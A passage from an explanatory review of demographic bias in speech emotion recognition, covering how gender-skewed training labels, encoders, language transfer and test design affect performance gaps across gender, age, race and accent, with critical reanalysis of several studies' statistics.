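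Other evidence is weaker still. *Modeling speech emotion with label variance and analyzing performance across speakers*, from Apple, reports on a model trained on more men than women. In an in-house test, the model's average recall was above 0.75 for 13.8% of men and 7.1% of women, and the paper suggests that the training imbalance contributed to the difference. These percentages fit 4 of 29 men and 1 of 14 women, so one more woman above 0.75 would have closed the gap.

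No experiment in speech emotion recognition seems to have changed a group's share of the training data while keeping everything else the same, including the mix of emotions. *Exploring Gender Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Technology* (2025) did something similar for transcription, raising women's share of the training data from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. With no women, the word error rate was 8.5% for women and 8.4% for men. With 10% women, it was 8.2% for women and 9.6% for men. The overall error rate was lowest, at 7.6%, with 70% women. Emotion recognition may behave differently, but it would be unsafe to assume that leaving out a group always produces a gap in error rates.

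### When the voice is a clue to the label

Suppose that 40% of women's training recordings and 10% of men's are labeled "happy". Even if the model isn't given the speaker's sex, pitch and resonance usually reveal it. In *Toward Fair Speech Technologies*, Lin and colleagues point out that speech blends identity, accent and emotion into one continuous signal, so the speaker's sex can't be removed from a recording as cleanly as "he" or "she" can be deleted from a text.

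Bayes' rule shows how much difference the clue makes:

odds of "happy" after hearing the recording = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the strength of the acoustic evidence, meaning how many times more common that sound is in happy speech than in other speech. The odds beforehand are 0.4 ÷ 0.6 for a woman and 0.1 ÷ 0.9 for a man. "Happy" becomes more likely than not when the final odds exceed 1, so the likelihood ratio has to exceed

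0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5 for a woman

0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9 for a man

A man's recording therefore needs six times as much acoustic evidence as a woman's to be labelled "happy", whatever the threshold. If a cheerful recording has a likelihood ratio of 4, the probability of "happy" is 73% for a woman and 31% for a man. With eight emotions and the threshold of 0.125 that many studies use, the likelihood ratio needed is 0.21 for a woman and 1.29 for a man.

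In a hypothetical set of 100 happy recordings from each sex, 50 recordings per sex have a likelihood ratio above 9, 40 fall between 1.5 and 9, and 10 fall below 1.5. The model's recall will be 90% for women, whose recordings need a ratio above 1.5 to be labeled happy, and 50% for men, whose recordings need a ratio above 9.

If men really sound happy in only 10% of the recordings the model is used on, relying on the speaker's sex makes its labels more accurate overall, though it still misses more happy men than happy women. But if the difference between the sexes is only an artifact of the corpus, the model makes extra mistakes with no gain in accuracy.

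Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, give a general version of this argument, which they apply to images, text and medical data. With x for the recording, y for the label, c for the features that really indicate the label and a for an attribute such as sex:

P(y | x) = [P(c | y) ÷ P(c)] × [P(a | y, c) ÷ P(a | c)] × P(y)

The middle term is the evidence from the speaker's sex. In the example, with equal numbers of women and men, 25% of all recordings are happy. Before the model considers any other evidence, the term multiplies that 25% by 1.6 for a woman's voice, giving 40%, and by 0.4 for a man's, giving 10%. If both sexes had the same mix of labels, the term would equal 1 and have no effect, even if one sex were rare in the data.

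### Skewing the training data on purpose

The best experimental evidence comes from *EMO-Debias*, in which Lin and colleagues deliberately strengthened the link between gender and emotion before comparing ways to reduce bias. They used recordings with a majority label from MSP-Podcast and CREMA-D, and set the gender ratio for each emotion at 1:1, 1:5, 1:10, 1:20 or 1:40. They skewed the training data and the development data used for tuning, but left the test data unchanged. The model used WavLM as its encoder.

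The skew favoured men for some emotions and women for others. In MSP-Podcast, men supplied most of the anger, disgust, happiness and neutral speech, while women supplied most of the contempt, fear, sadness and surprise. At a skew of 1:20, the training data had 13,771 neutral recordings by men and 688 by women, but only 102 sad recordings by men and 2,051 by women. In CREMA-D, men supplied most of the anger, disgust and neutral speech, and women supplied most of the fear, happiness and sadness.

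| Ratio | MSP-Podcast macro-F1 | MSP-Podcast true-positive-rate gap | MSP-Podcast false-positive-rate gap | CREMA-D macro-F1 | CREMA-D true-positive-rate gap | CREMA-D false-positive-rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 1:5 | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| 1:10 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| 1:20 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
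| 1:40 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.16 |

The true-positive-rate gap more than doubled on MSP-Podcast and tripled on CREMA-D, but macro-F1 barely changed, so a developer who checked only macro-F1 would have noticed nothing on MSP-Podcast. The demographic parity gap also grew, from 0.08 to 0.14 on MSP-Podcast and from 0.04 to 0.12 on CREMA-D, as expected if the model was using gender as a clue.

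The results have no error ranges, but the trend is steady and the final gaps are too large to be due to chance. The gaps at 1:1 are harder to interpret. By the method used earlier for small test groups, chance alone would produce a gap of about 0.035 on the MSP-Podcast test set, so the measured 0.08 probably includes a real difference between women and men. The 0.10 gap on CREMA-D could easily be noise because its test groups are much smaller.

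Under Bayes' rule, the effect could be much stronger. At 1:20, the training data has about three sad recordings for every neutral one among women, and about 0.007 among men. A man's recording would need roughly 20 × 20 = 400 times as much evidence as a woman's to count as sad rather than neutral. The model evidently relied less on gender than that. One likely reason is that it trained on the shares of annotators' votes, so a man's recording labeled "neutral" could still include a vote or two for sadness.

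The experiment is weaker evidence of what happens when one gender is scarce. Lin and colleagues justify their ratios by citing speech collections in which men far outnumber women, such as an early English version of Common Voice with more than nine men for every woman. But in their 1:20 version of MSP-Podcast, women still supply 15% of the training recordings. The mix of emotions changes far more, with sadness making up 47% of women's recordings and 0.4% of men's.

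Researchers would have to cut women's recordings by the same proportion for every emotion to test scarcity. They would keep the totals equal and change only the mix to test the link between gender and emotion alone. *EMO-Debias* changes both at once. The total amount of training data may also have changed between ratios, since the paper publishes recording counts only for the 1:20 version.

The skew is also much stronger than any in the original podcasts. In the untouched test set, sadness accounts for about 7% of recordings for both sexes, and happiness for 33% of women's and 29% of men's. By Bayes' rule, a man's recording would need only about 1.2 times as much evidence as a woman's to be classified as happy.

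### Corpora with equal numbers of women and men

A corpus with as many men as women can still teach a model to treat gender as a clue to emotion. CREMA-D is nearly balanced between the sexes, but men's recordings are labelled neutral much more often than women's (68% against 50% in the test part described earlier). If the training parts are similar, the model needs about twice as much evidence to label a woman's recording neutral as it does for a man's. To find this imbalance, corpus makers need to count speakers or recordings by gender within each emotion, not just overall.

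*Emo-bias* looked for the same link in six corpora that nobody had deliberately skewed. For each emotion, Lin and colleagues compared the difference between women's and men's training labels with the difference in F1. With WavLM, the correlation ranged from 0.58 to 0.92 in the four acted corpora but was only about 0.4 in the two podcast corpora.

These correlations probably overstate the effect, because F1 depends on the mix of labels. If the test data has the same mix as the training data, some correlation would appear even if the model were unbiased. Each correlation is also calculated from only a few emotions (four for MSP-IMPROV).

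If each emotion had equal numbers of women and men, the speaker's gender would no longer be a clue to the emotion, but the gap of 0.08 at a 1:1 ratio on MSP-Podcast suggests that some difference would remain. Women and men may express an emotion differently, or annotators may judge them differently. The encoder may also contribute, though the evidence for that is weak.

Exact balance may not be necessary. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, calculated how a simple classifier would perform with 117,649 different mixes of four groups (two labels, each with two versions of another attribute). Perfect balance gave an average accuracy of 0.921 across the groups, and a tenth of the mixes reached at least 0.918. In experiments with images and text, they also found unbalanced mixes that did about as well as balanced ones. If this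 holds for speech, a project that can't collect enough recordings of frightened men could still train a good model, but nobody has tested that.

### Emotions that aren't on the list

In the formula from *Change is Hard*, P(y) is how common an emotion is. The training data for the 2025 podcast challenge had 26 times as many neutral recordings as fearful ones, so a recording needs 26 times as much evidence for fear as for neutral before fear becomes the more likely label, unless the training gives rare emotions extra weight. The Apple study shows the likely result. Its model labelled most sad recordings neutral and tended to label surprise as happiness, which was more common than surprise in the training data. The correct emotion was often the model's second choice.

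A model can't predict an emotion outside its label set, however strong the evidence, and it must divide all of the probability among the emotions on its list. Suppose a model with a long list would give an embarrassed caller 0.70 for embarrassment, 0.15 for sadness, 0.10 for neutral and 0.05 for fear. If embarrassment is removed and the other probabilities are scaled up to sum to one, sadness goes from a weak second choice to a fairly confident answer at 0.50, with neutral at 0.33 and fear at 0.17.

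A model that can choose several emotions still can't output "none of these". With K emotions, the average probability is always 1/K, so at least one emotion will exceed the usual threshold of 1/K unless all the probabilities are equal.

Few studies have directly measured which labels a model gives to emotions missing from its training data. *MAJIC* (2026) tested a system based on the movements that produce speech on two such emotions. The system confused 20% of excited recordings with happiness and 30% of calm ones with sadness. Mistaking excitement for happiness may do little harm, but a calm person labeled sad could get the wrong response. Only three people took part, so the percentages are very rough.

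A larger test suggests that the sound often contains enough information to identify an emotion, and that the fixed list of labels is the obstacle. The model in *Audio System One Model* (2026) takes the name of an emotion as text and outputs yes or no. On 1,000 MSP-Podcast recordings, it scored 0.714 for eight emotions that were not among its training labels, compared with 0.762 for emotions that were. The score is the chance that the model ranks a recording with the emotion above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. A model like this can reject every emotion it is given, but it can detect an emotion such as embarrassment only if someone thinks to name it.

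### Test sets with the same gap

Suppose a model is right 70% of the time for people under 60 and 40% of the time for people over 60. If older people supply 2% of the test recordings, its overall accuracy on the test will be 69.4%, close to the 70% it would get without them. If a quarter of the users are over 60, its accuracy in use will be 62.5%.

When the test data has the same link between gender and emotion as the training data, bias can raise the model's score. *EMO-Debias* exposed the growing gap because it kept the test set the same. If it had skewed the test set too, relying on gender would have helped the model get more recordings right.

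Reusing training speakers in the test set also inflates scores. In *Beyond Accuracy*, accuracy on RAVDESS fell from 85% to 71% when none of the test speakers appeared in the training data. On EARS, it fell from 80% to 50%. *Beyond Accuracy* also found that two published results on EMO-DB, both around 85%, held up reasonably well for the four emotions the original studies kept, but accuracy fell sharply when the test covered all seven.

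Averages can hide failures even when the test speakers are new. In the Apple study, replacing conventional sound features with WavLM raised average recall from 0.58 to 0.69 on a large podcast test set. But the share of speakers with an average recall above 0.75 rose only from 2.3% to 3.1%.

After a correction for gender bias, a test in one language can also miss a large gap that remains in another. In *Is It Still Fair?*, giving more weight to under-represented combinations of gender and emotion reduced the equalized-odds gap for anger from 0.38 to 0.17 on English podcasts, but only from 0.46 to 0.42 on Mandarin podcasts.

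## How differently do the systems treat women and men?

When scores are averaged over emotions, most speech emotion models show a gap of only a few points between women and men, and usually do slightly better on women. Gaps on single emotions are often much larger. Which sex the models do worse on depends on the emotion, the corpus and the measure, so the evidence doesn't support a general claim that they work worse for either sex.

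### An early result on arousal

One of the first measurements came from Cogito, a company that works with call centre audio. In *Gender de-biasing in speech emotion recognition*, Gorrostieta, Lotfian and colleagues (2019) trained a model to score arousal on an early release of MSP-Podcast. Women supplied 18% of the training clips and 67% of the test clips.

They compared the model's scores with the annotators' ratings using the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC), where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none:

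CCC = 2ρσₓσᵧ ÷ [σₓ² + σᵧ² + (μₓ − μᵧ)²]

Here x stands for the model's scores, y for the ratings, μ for an average, σ for a standard deviation and ρ for the ordinary correlation. The CCC was 0.684 overall, but 0.234 lower for women than for men. Gorrostieta and colleagues suggest two causes: women were scarce in the training data, and the model's conventional sound features may suit low voices better. They didn't test either explanation separately.

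The size of this gap should be interpreted with some caution, because CCC depends on how widely a group's ratings vary. For example, a model's errors could have a standard deviation of 0.7 points on the seven-point scale for both sexes. If men's ratings had a standard deviation of 1.0 and women's 0.6, the CCC would be 0.80 for men and 0.60 for women. The paper doesn't give the spread of ratings for each sex. The researchers also split the clips into low and high arousal and compared recall for each class. The differences across the two classes added up to only 0.067 in men's favor, although differences in opposite directions would partly cancel out in that sum.

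Other early results are mixed. *EMOVOME* (2024), which introduces a dataset of spontaneous speech, reviews three earlier studies of Spanish corpora. Two found higher accuracy for men. The third found 90.9% for women and 89.4% for men, but its corpus had only one speaker of each sex. *EMOVOME* also cites a study in which emotion was hard to recognize in largely the same speakers, whichever encoder was used. In a corpus with few speakers of each sex, one or two such people could create a gender gap.

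### Ninety-six models and six corpora

*Emo-bias* is the broadest comparison so far. Lin and colleagues trained 96 models, one for each combination of six corpora and 16 kinds of input (15 encoders plus conventional sound features). Four of the corpora are in English, and two, BIIC-Podcast and NNIME, are in Mandarin. NNIME is an acted corpus with eleven emotions.

The table covers the four emotions that all six corpora share, and averages the gaps across the nine encoders that have published results for each emotion. Each figure is women's F1 minus men's, in percentage points, so a positive figure means the models did better on women's speech.

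| Corpus | Anger | Sadness | Neutral | Happiness | Macro-F1, all emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP-Podcast | 9.0 | −1.8 | −3.2 | 1.7 | −0.2 |
| BIIC-Podcast | 2.3 | 8.5 | −25.4 | 28.8 | 1.6 |
| CREMA-D | 1.5 | 8.6 | −2.7 | 9.0 | 2.9 |
| IEMOCAP | 5.2 | 2.1 | −4.1 | 7.6 | 2.0 |
| MSP-IMPROV | 1.8 | 9.2 | −5.6 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| NNIME | −6.6 | 2.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Macro-F1 was higher for women than for men in 46 of the 54 combinations of encoder and corpus. The difference was small, and it disappeared on MSP-Podcast, the largest of the English corpora.

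The gaps between women and men are much larger for single emotions. On average, the models recognised happiness better in women's speech in all six corpora, and neutral speech better in men in five. The two largest gaps were both on BIIC-Podcast, where every encoder's F1 was 27 to 30 points higher for women on happiness and 24 to 28 points higher for men on neutral speech. On MSP-Podcast, anger had the largest gap, 8 to 10 points in women's favour.

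An F1 gap of this size may arise because the model finds fewer of the happy men, or because more of the men it labels happy are not happy. The published figures aren't enough to tell which. F1 also depends on the mix of labels, so a difference in that mix between women and men could account for much of the gap.

The gap between women and men depended more on the corpus than on the encoder. Averaged over all emotions, it varied by only 1.4 points among the 15 encoders, but ranged from 3.4 points on IEMOCAP to 9.7 on BIIC-Podcast among the corpora. Lin and colleagues call two encoders, Modified CPC and XLS-R, the most biased, but their gaps are larger than the others' by less than a point or so, and they report no error ranges.

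### What a gap of zero means

For disgust on BIIC-Podcast, the gap was exactly 0.0 with all nine encoders. F1 was probably zero for both women and men, meaning that no model correctly identified a single disgusted recording. Otherwise, nine different models would each have had to recognize disgust equally well in both sexes, to a tenth of a point, which is very unlikely. The paper doesn't publish F1 for each sex, so the zero scores are an inference, but other results fit it. Five of the nine encoders also had a gap of 0.0 for disgust on IEMOCAP, which has very little of it, and four of the nine did for fear on BIIC-Podcast.

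These zeros lower the average gaps. With WavLM on BIIC-Podcast, the average gap is 9.9 points over eight emotions, but 11.4 without disgust. A buyer who reads "no gender gap on disgust" in a product's documentation should therefore ask how often the product recognizes disgust at all.

### A Mandarin pattern?

Lin and colleagues also report that models trained on the two Mandarin corpora do better on women's positive emotions and men's negative ones. To measure this, they add up the women-minus-men gaps for positive emotions and subtract the gaps for negative emotions, handling surprise separately because it can be pleasant or unpleasant. The result was positive for all 16 kinds of input on both Mandarin corpora, but sometimes positive and sometimes negative on the English corpora.

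However, the measure can be positive even when men don't do better on negative emotions. With WavLM on BIIC-Podcast, F1 was higher for women on anger, sadness, contempt and fear as well as on happiness, but the measure was still 10.7 points because the gap on happiness was so large. The two Mandarin corpora also differ too much to establish a pattern for Mandarin speech. The gaps on neutral and happiness are huge in BIIC-Podcast but only half a point in NNIME.

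### How closely the gaps follow the labels

With WavLM, the gaps in F1 tended to follow differences between women's and men's training labels. The correlation was positive for all 96 models, ranging from 0.35 to 1.00 in the four acted corpora and from 0.22 to 0.62 in the two podcast corpora.

The highest correlations are weaker evidence than they appear. The correlation of 1.00 comes from MSP-IMPROV, which has only four emotions. With only four data points, a correlation must exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and only two of the 16 on MSP-IMPROV do. The podcast corpora have eight emotions, so the threshold is about 0.71, but none of their correlations reaches it.

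The agreement among the encoders is weaker evidence than it seems, because they were all trained on the same labels and tested on the same recordings. The experiment with deliberately skewed training data is stronger evidence that the mix of labels matters.

### Do encoders carry a bias of their own?

An encoder could learn to associate women's voices with pleasantness during its earlier training on general speech, even though no emotion corpus contains that association. Two studies disagree about whether the association affects emotion recognition.

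Slaughter, Greenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-trained Speech Processing Models Contain Human-Like Biases*, adapted a test that researchers had used on text and image models. They took 60 recordings of women and 60 of men reading the same paragraph, along with 60 pleasant and 60 unpleasant clips by six young actors. The test compares the encoder's vectors for these recordings:

s = average similarity to pleasant clips − average similarity to unpleasant clips

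d = (average s for women − average s for men) ÷ standard deviation of s

A positive d means that women's voices lie closer to pleasant speech than men's do. For example, if s averages 0.03 for women and 0.01 for men, with a standard deviation of 0.02, d is 1.0. Fourteen of the 16 encoders had a positive d, and people show the same tendency in psychological tests of implicit associations.

The researchers then trained a valence model on top of each encoder and used it to score the same recordings. In 66 of 96 tests (69%), the group that the encoder placed closer to pleasant speech also received the higher valence scores. Only 16 of those tests compare women with men. The others cover age, race, disability, accent, and human versus synthetic voices.

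*Emo-bias* applied the same test to its 15 encoders and found a positive d for every one. Lin and colleagues then checked whether encoders with a stronger association also produced a larger valence gap in F1. With the acted clips that Slaughter and colleagues used, the correlation across encoders ranged from −0.56 to 0.56, depending on the emotion corpus. Changing the pleasant and unpleasant clips could also reverse the sign. For models trained on MSP-Podcast, the correlation was 0.44 with the acted English clips and −0.43 with clips from NNIME. Lin and colleagues conclude that bias in the encoder hardly carries over to the emotion models.

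The table sets the two tests side by side.

| | Slaughter and colleagues | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Groups compared | Six pairs, including women and men | Women and men |
| Training data for the emotion model | 1,800 acted clips by six actors | At least 4,000 clips per model, acted or from podcasts |
| Outcome | Which group receives higher valence scores | Difference in F1 between positive and negative emotions |
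| Test of a link | Whether the direction agrees | Whether a stronger association goes with a larger gap |

Lin and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the amount of training data and to the difference between comparing directions and comparing strengths. The studies also measure different outcomes, which may matter more and means that both findings could be correct. If an encoder made every woman sound slightly happier, women's valence scores would rise, as in the first study. Their F1 for happiness could rise or fall, because the model would find more of the happy women but also mislabel more of the neutral ones.

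Each test also has weaknesses. In the first, 82% of the encoder results matched the direction of the known human bias. If the valence models had favoured the same groups in 75% of tests for some unrelated reason, the encoders and valence models would have agreed 66% of the time by chance, close to the observed 69%. The acted clips that define "pleasant" also come from the corpus used to train the valence models, which makes agreement more likely. No one rated how pleasant the women and men reading the paragraph sounded, so a higher score for women isn't necessarily a mistake.

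The second test has only 15 encoders, so a correlation would need to exceed about 0.51 to stand out from chance, and the test could easily miss a moderate effect. Because every encoder leaned towards women, the test also can't show what would happen with one that didn't.

Other results in *Emo-bias* support its conclusion better. With the same 15 encoders, the valence gap was positive on both Mandarin corpora and negative on MSP-IMPROV. An encoder's association with pleasantness can't explain a gap that changes direction with the training corpus. It may still contribute, but the emotion corpus seems to matter more. Work on other tasks doesn't settle the question. For example, *Acoustic-Based Gender Differentiation in Speech-Aware Language Models* (Choi, Seol and colleagues, 2025) traces a preference for stereotypically male answers mainly to a speech encoder, but the models it studied were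 answering questions, not recognizing emotion.

### From English podcasts to Mandarin ones

Products often serve people whose speech differs from the training data. *Is It Still Fair?* trained models on English podcasts, adapted them to Mandarin, and tested them in both languages. It compared five methods on four emotions, using two measures of the gap between women and men. The gaps were already substantial in English, and in all 40 comparisons they were larger in Mandarin.

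The table shows results averaged over the four emotions for the best ordinary adaptation method, with and without reweighting. Reweighting gives extra weight to rare combinations of gender and emotion.

| | Parity gap, English | Parity gap, Mandarin | Equalized-odds gap, English | Equalized-odds gap, Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without reweighting | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| With reweighting | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.44 |

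A parity gap of 0.55 would mean, for example, that a model detects an emotion in 70% of women's clips and 15% of men's.

The paper concludes that reweighting on English data brings no significant improvement in Mandarin, but in its results the parity gap fell by almost as much in Mandarin (0.18) as in English (0.19). The equalized-odds gap fell less in Mandarin (0.09) than in English (0.14). The Mandarin gaps started much higher, so after reweighting they were about as large as the English gaps had been before it, or larger. For anger, the parity gap after reweighting was 0.16 in English and 0.32 in Mandarin.

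It is less clear that crossing from one language to another caused the larger gaps. In *Emo-bias*, models trained and tested on BIIC-Podcast alone also had gaps more than twice as large as those on MSP-Podcast. Something about this Mandarin corpus, such as its mix of labels for women and men, may therefore enlarge the gap regardless of how a model is trained. To separate the two explanations, the study would have needed a comparison model trained on Mandarin speech from the start.

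The direction of the gap varied between methods, and even between two tables for the same method. In one table, the reweighted model's average recall for anger in Mandarin is 50% for men and 58% for women. In the other, it is 53% for men and 45% for women. Guessing would score 50%, so the model could barely detect anger in Mandarin. The study is reasonable evidence that gaps grow in a new corpus, but it can't show whether women or men would be worse off.

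### Speech language models and dubbed television

Speech language models take audio as input and answer questions about it in words. A user can ask one which emotion a recording expresses without training it on an emotion corpus. *ERM-MinMaxGAP* benchmarks five such models on the sitcom *Friends* in English, German and Japanese, and proposes a training method for narrowing the gaps.

The recordings come from *MELD-ST* (2024), a dataset for speech translation that matches English lines from the show with their German or Japanese versions. Each line has one of seven emotion labels. The benchmark's researchers added each speaker's gender by checking the video, the audio and the cast list. They ran every model twice, once with the audio alone and once with the audio and a correct transcript. The table shows results for the three languages together. The gender gap is the average absolute difference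 between women and men in true positive rate, false positive rate, accuracy and weighted F1, in percentage points.

| Model | Accuracy, audio only | Accuracy, with transcript | Gender gap, audio only | Gender gap, with transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 33% | 31% | 5.5 | 4.4 |
| Voxtral-Mini-3B | 45% | 55% | 5.6 | 3.3 |
| GPT-4o mini audio | 45% | 52% | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| Kimi-Audio | 40% | 43% | 5.3 | 4.0 |
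| Ultravox 0.4 | 25% | 31% | 1.9 | 4.9 |

Transcripts raised accuracy for four of the five models. They narrowed the gap between women and men for three models and widened it for the other two. The gap narrowed in nine of the 15 combinations of model and language. For GPT-4o mini audio, the transcript reduced the gap in English from 6.0 to 4.2 points but increased it in Japanese from 2.6 to 4.3.

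Ultravox had the smallest gap on audio alone, but it was also the least accurate model, so its small gap isn't evidence that it is fair. Adding the transcript made Ultravox more accurate, but its gap more than doubled.

Many of these differences are close to what chance would produce. The English test has 501 lines by women and 459 by men. For a model with 45% accuracy, the difference between the two groups has a standard error of about 3.2 points, so a model that is equally accurate for women and men would typically still show a gap of two or three points. The published gaps are also absolute values, so they don't show whether a model was less accurate for women or for men.

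Dubbed television is useful for comparing languages because the characters are in the same scenes and say equivalent lines in each version. This largely removes the differences in topics, situations and mix of emotions found between English and Japanese corpora in most research. The match is closest between English and Japanese, which have the same number of lines by women and by men in every part of the dataset. The German set is somewhat larger.

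Six main characters, three women and three men, speak most of the lines in *Friends*, so a gap between women and men in the English test may reflect how a few actors deliver their lines. Because other performers voice the German and Japanese versions, a change in the gap from one language to another could come from the casting.

The labels come from the English dataset. If a Japanese voice actor plays an angry line with restraint, the line is still labeled as anger, and a model that classifies it as calm is marked wrong. Lower accuracy in Japanese could therefore reflect differences between the original performance and the dub as well as weaker models. Sitcom dialogue is also scripted and often exaggerated for laughs. The benchmark shows that a transcript doesn't reliably fix gender gaps, but its figures can't be used to predict how the models would treat women and men in ordinary conversation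 in any of the three languages.

### Emotional intensity in acted speech and parliament

Other models process video and sound together. Licht (2026), in *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs*, used several of them to rate the intensity of emotion in RAVDESS recordings from 1 to 5, and compared their ratings with the average of ten human ratings. The recordings included the actors' faces as well as their voices, so the results are only partly about speech.

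The table shows the average error for men and women on a scale converted to run from 0 to 1. Negative figures mean the model rated the emotion as less intense than people did.

| Model | Error for men | Error for women | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Omni Thinking | −0.064 | −0.062 | 0.002 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | −0.074 | −0.063 | 0.011 |
| Qwen2.5 Omni 7B | −0.107 | −0.058 | 0.049 |
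| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.138 | −0.073 | 0.066 |
| Qwen3 Omni Instruct | −0.157 | −0.077 | 0.080 |

All five models underrated both sexes, and Licht reports that four of them underrated men more than women by a statistically significant margin. The largest difference, 0.080, is about a third of a point on the original scale.

The statistical test exaggerates the certainty of these results. Licht recalculated the errors on 120 random resamples of the clips and ran a t-test on the resamples. With enough resamples, even a trivial difference becomes significant in such a test. A fairer check is to divide each difference by its own standard error, which can be calculated from the published effect sizes. The ratio is about 0.7 for Gemini 3 Flash Preview, well below the usual threshold of 2, and between 3.8 and 6.1 for the three models with the largest gaps. The evidence is therefore good for three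 models rather than four. Even this check overstates the certainty, because the 624 test clips come from only 12 actors.

Acted speech is useful here because every actor performs the same script and set of emotions, so neither the words nor the mix of emotions can produce the difference, though the actors themselves still can. Human raters scored the women about 0.055 higher than the men, after allowing for the emotion and intensity the actors were asked to perform. Perhaps the women acted more forcefully, or perhaps the raters perceived the same force as stronger in a woman. In the second case, the models add their own bias to the raters', and for Qwen3 Omni Instruct the two together would make women appear roughly 0.135 more intense than men, or more than half a point on the five-point scale.

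This result is compatible with the 2019 finding that arousal scores were less accurate for women. A model can consistently underrate men and still rank their recordings well, while its scores for women are right on average but scattered. The two studies also used very different systems and recordings.

Licht ran the same models on 314 excerpts from debates in the Canadian House of Commons to see whether the pattern holds outside the laboratory. Relative to the human ratings, four of the five again scored men lower than women, by 0.024 to 0.034, while Qwen2.5 Omni scored women lower, by 0.039. With the same correction, only the Qwen2.5 Omni difference reaches the threshold. The models also followed the human ratings much less closely than on RAVDESS, with a best correlation of 0.46 compared with 0.72. Qwen2.5 Omni had underrated men more than women in the acted clips, so a test on actors would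 have predicted the wrong direction for its bias in real speeches.

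## How do the systems perform across age, race, accent and health?

There is much less direct evidence on age, race, accent and health than on gender. The main accuracy figures for race, and some of those for age, come from one acted corpus with 91 speakers. The main figures for health come from 43 patients in two countries. The best evidence on accent is a test of whether models rate some voices as less pleasant than others. The size of every gap is uncertain, but those with a known direction usually disadvantage older speakers, Black speakers, people with foreign accents and people with speech disorders.

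### Age and race on CREMA-D

In *Mitigating Subgroup Disparities*, Lin and colleagues measured an ordinary model's performance gaps on CREMA-D across the three age groups and three racial groups described earlier, as a baseline for testing a remedy.

| Characteristic | Groups | True-positive-rate gap | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 2 | 0.278 | 0.103 |
| Race | 3 | 0.183 | 0.111 |
| Age | 3 | 0.153 | 0.090 |

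With only two groups, a true-positive-rate gap of 0.183 could mean that the model correctly identifies 70% of one group's recordings of each emotion and 52% of the other's. Because the figures measure only the size of the gap, they don't show which age or racial group the model did worst on.

This is the model whose training data Lin and colleagues had deliberately skewed by gender. That explains the large gender gap, but it can also affect the other two rows. Suppose men supply 70% of one racial group's test recordings and 40% of another's, and race itself makes no difference. The gap between the two groups would still be

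(0.70 − 0.40) × 0.278 ≈ 0.08

which is a little under half of the gap reported for race.

The small number of actors adds more uncertainty. The results are averages over five test parts with about 18 actors each. Suppose three of the 18 belong to one group and 12 to another, and recall for an emotion varies between actors with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The difference between the groups then has a standard error of

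0.15 × √(1/3 + 1/12) ≈ 0.10

Averaging over the five parts makes the result less variable but doesn't bring it closer to zero, because chance differences count as positive in every part. Under these assumptions, chance and the gender skew together could produce a gap of about 0.13 even if the model treated every age and race alike. The measured gaps are somewhat larger, which suggests a real difference but doesn't establish one. The Weighted Attribute Fairness study, which used the same corpus, also found weaker effects for age and race than for sex.

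### Teenagers and adults over 55

*How to Explore Biases in Speech Emotion AI with Users?* (Borre, Wold and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 native Danish speakers aged 15 to 19 with 12 aged 55 to 82. Each participant said "It is time to get ready" eight times in English and eight in Danish, trying to sound happy, angry, sad or calm.

A pretrained model, which its developers had trained on MSP-Podcast, gave each attempt a score for valence and one for arousal. Participants treated the task as a game in which they tried to hit a target with their voices. The target for happiness, for example, was +0.4 for valence and +0.3 for arousal. The researchers measured how far each attempt landed from its target:

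distance = √[(valence − target valence)² + (arousal − target arousal)²]

The table shows the average distances, so lower is better. The last column gives the distance for a model that always returns zero on both scales, calculated from the targets used in the study's pilot.

| Emotion | Teenagers, English | Over-55s, English | Teenagers, Danish | Over-55s, Danish | Always zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
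| Angry | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Calm | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| Happy | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Sad | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.50 |

None of the eight differences between the age groups was statistically significant, and Borre and colleagues suggest that the model is fairly robust to age. But 12 people per group is too few to support that, because a study this small can rule out only very large gaps. For anger in English, the difference would have had to reach about 0.16 to be significant, nearly twice the 0.09 they observed.

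The model also did little better on anger and happiness than one that always returns zero, and sometimes did worse. If it barely recognizes these emotions in teenagers, its accuracy cannot drop much with older people.

The distances depend on the speakers' acting as well as on the model. One participant with acting experience did better than the others on all four emotions, while another tried to sound angry by speaking louder, but the model classified the speech as sad or calm. Without human ratings of the same recordings, nobody can tell whether the speaker or the model caused such an error.

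### Children and older adults

A larger age gap appears in the benchmark by Cahyawijaya and colleagues. Even when trained on both age groups, the model did worse on speakers aged 60 or over than on younger ones, especially in Mandarin, though differences in recording conditions could explain much of this.

A 2020 research competition asked teams to classify older people's speech into three levels of arousal and three of valence. One entry, *Is Everything Fine, Grandma?* (2020), reports that various models scored very differently on the development and test sets. A developer could therefore easily misjudge how well a system will work for older people whose speech wasn't used to develop it. The competition covered only older speakers, so its results can't show whether the models performed worse on them than on younger speakers.

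The evidence for children is indirect. In *Speaker Recognition for Children's Speech* (2012), Safavi, Najafian and colleagues found that the frequency ranges most useful for telling speakers apart are 11% to 38% higher in children than in adults. *End-to-end acoustic modelling for phone recognition of young readers* (2021) tested six systems that identify individual speech sounds, all trained on 150 hours of adult speech. Their error rates rose by an average of 51 percentage points on children's speech. The rate doubled for the most traditional design and rose tenfold for one of the newer ones.

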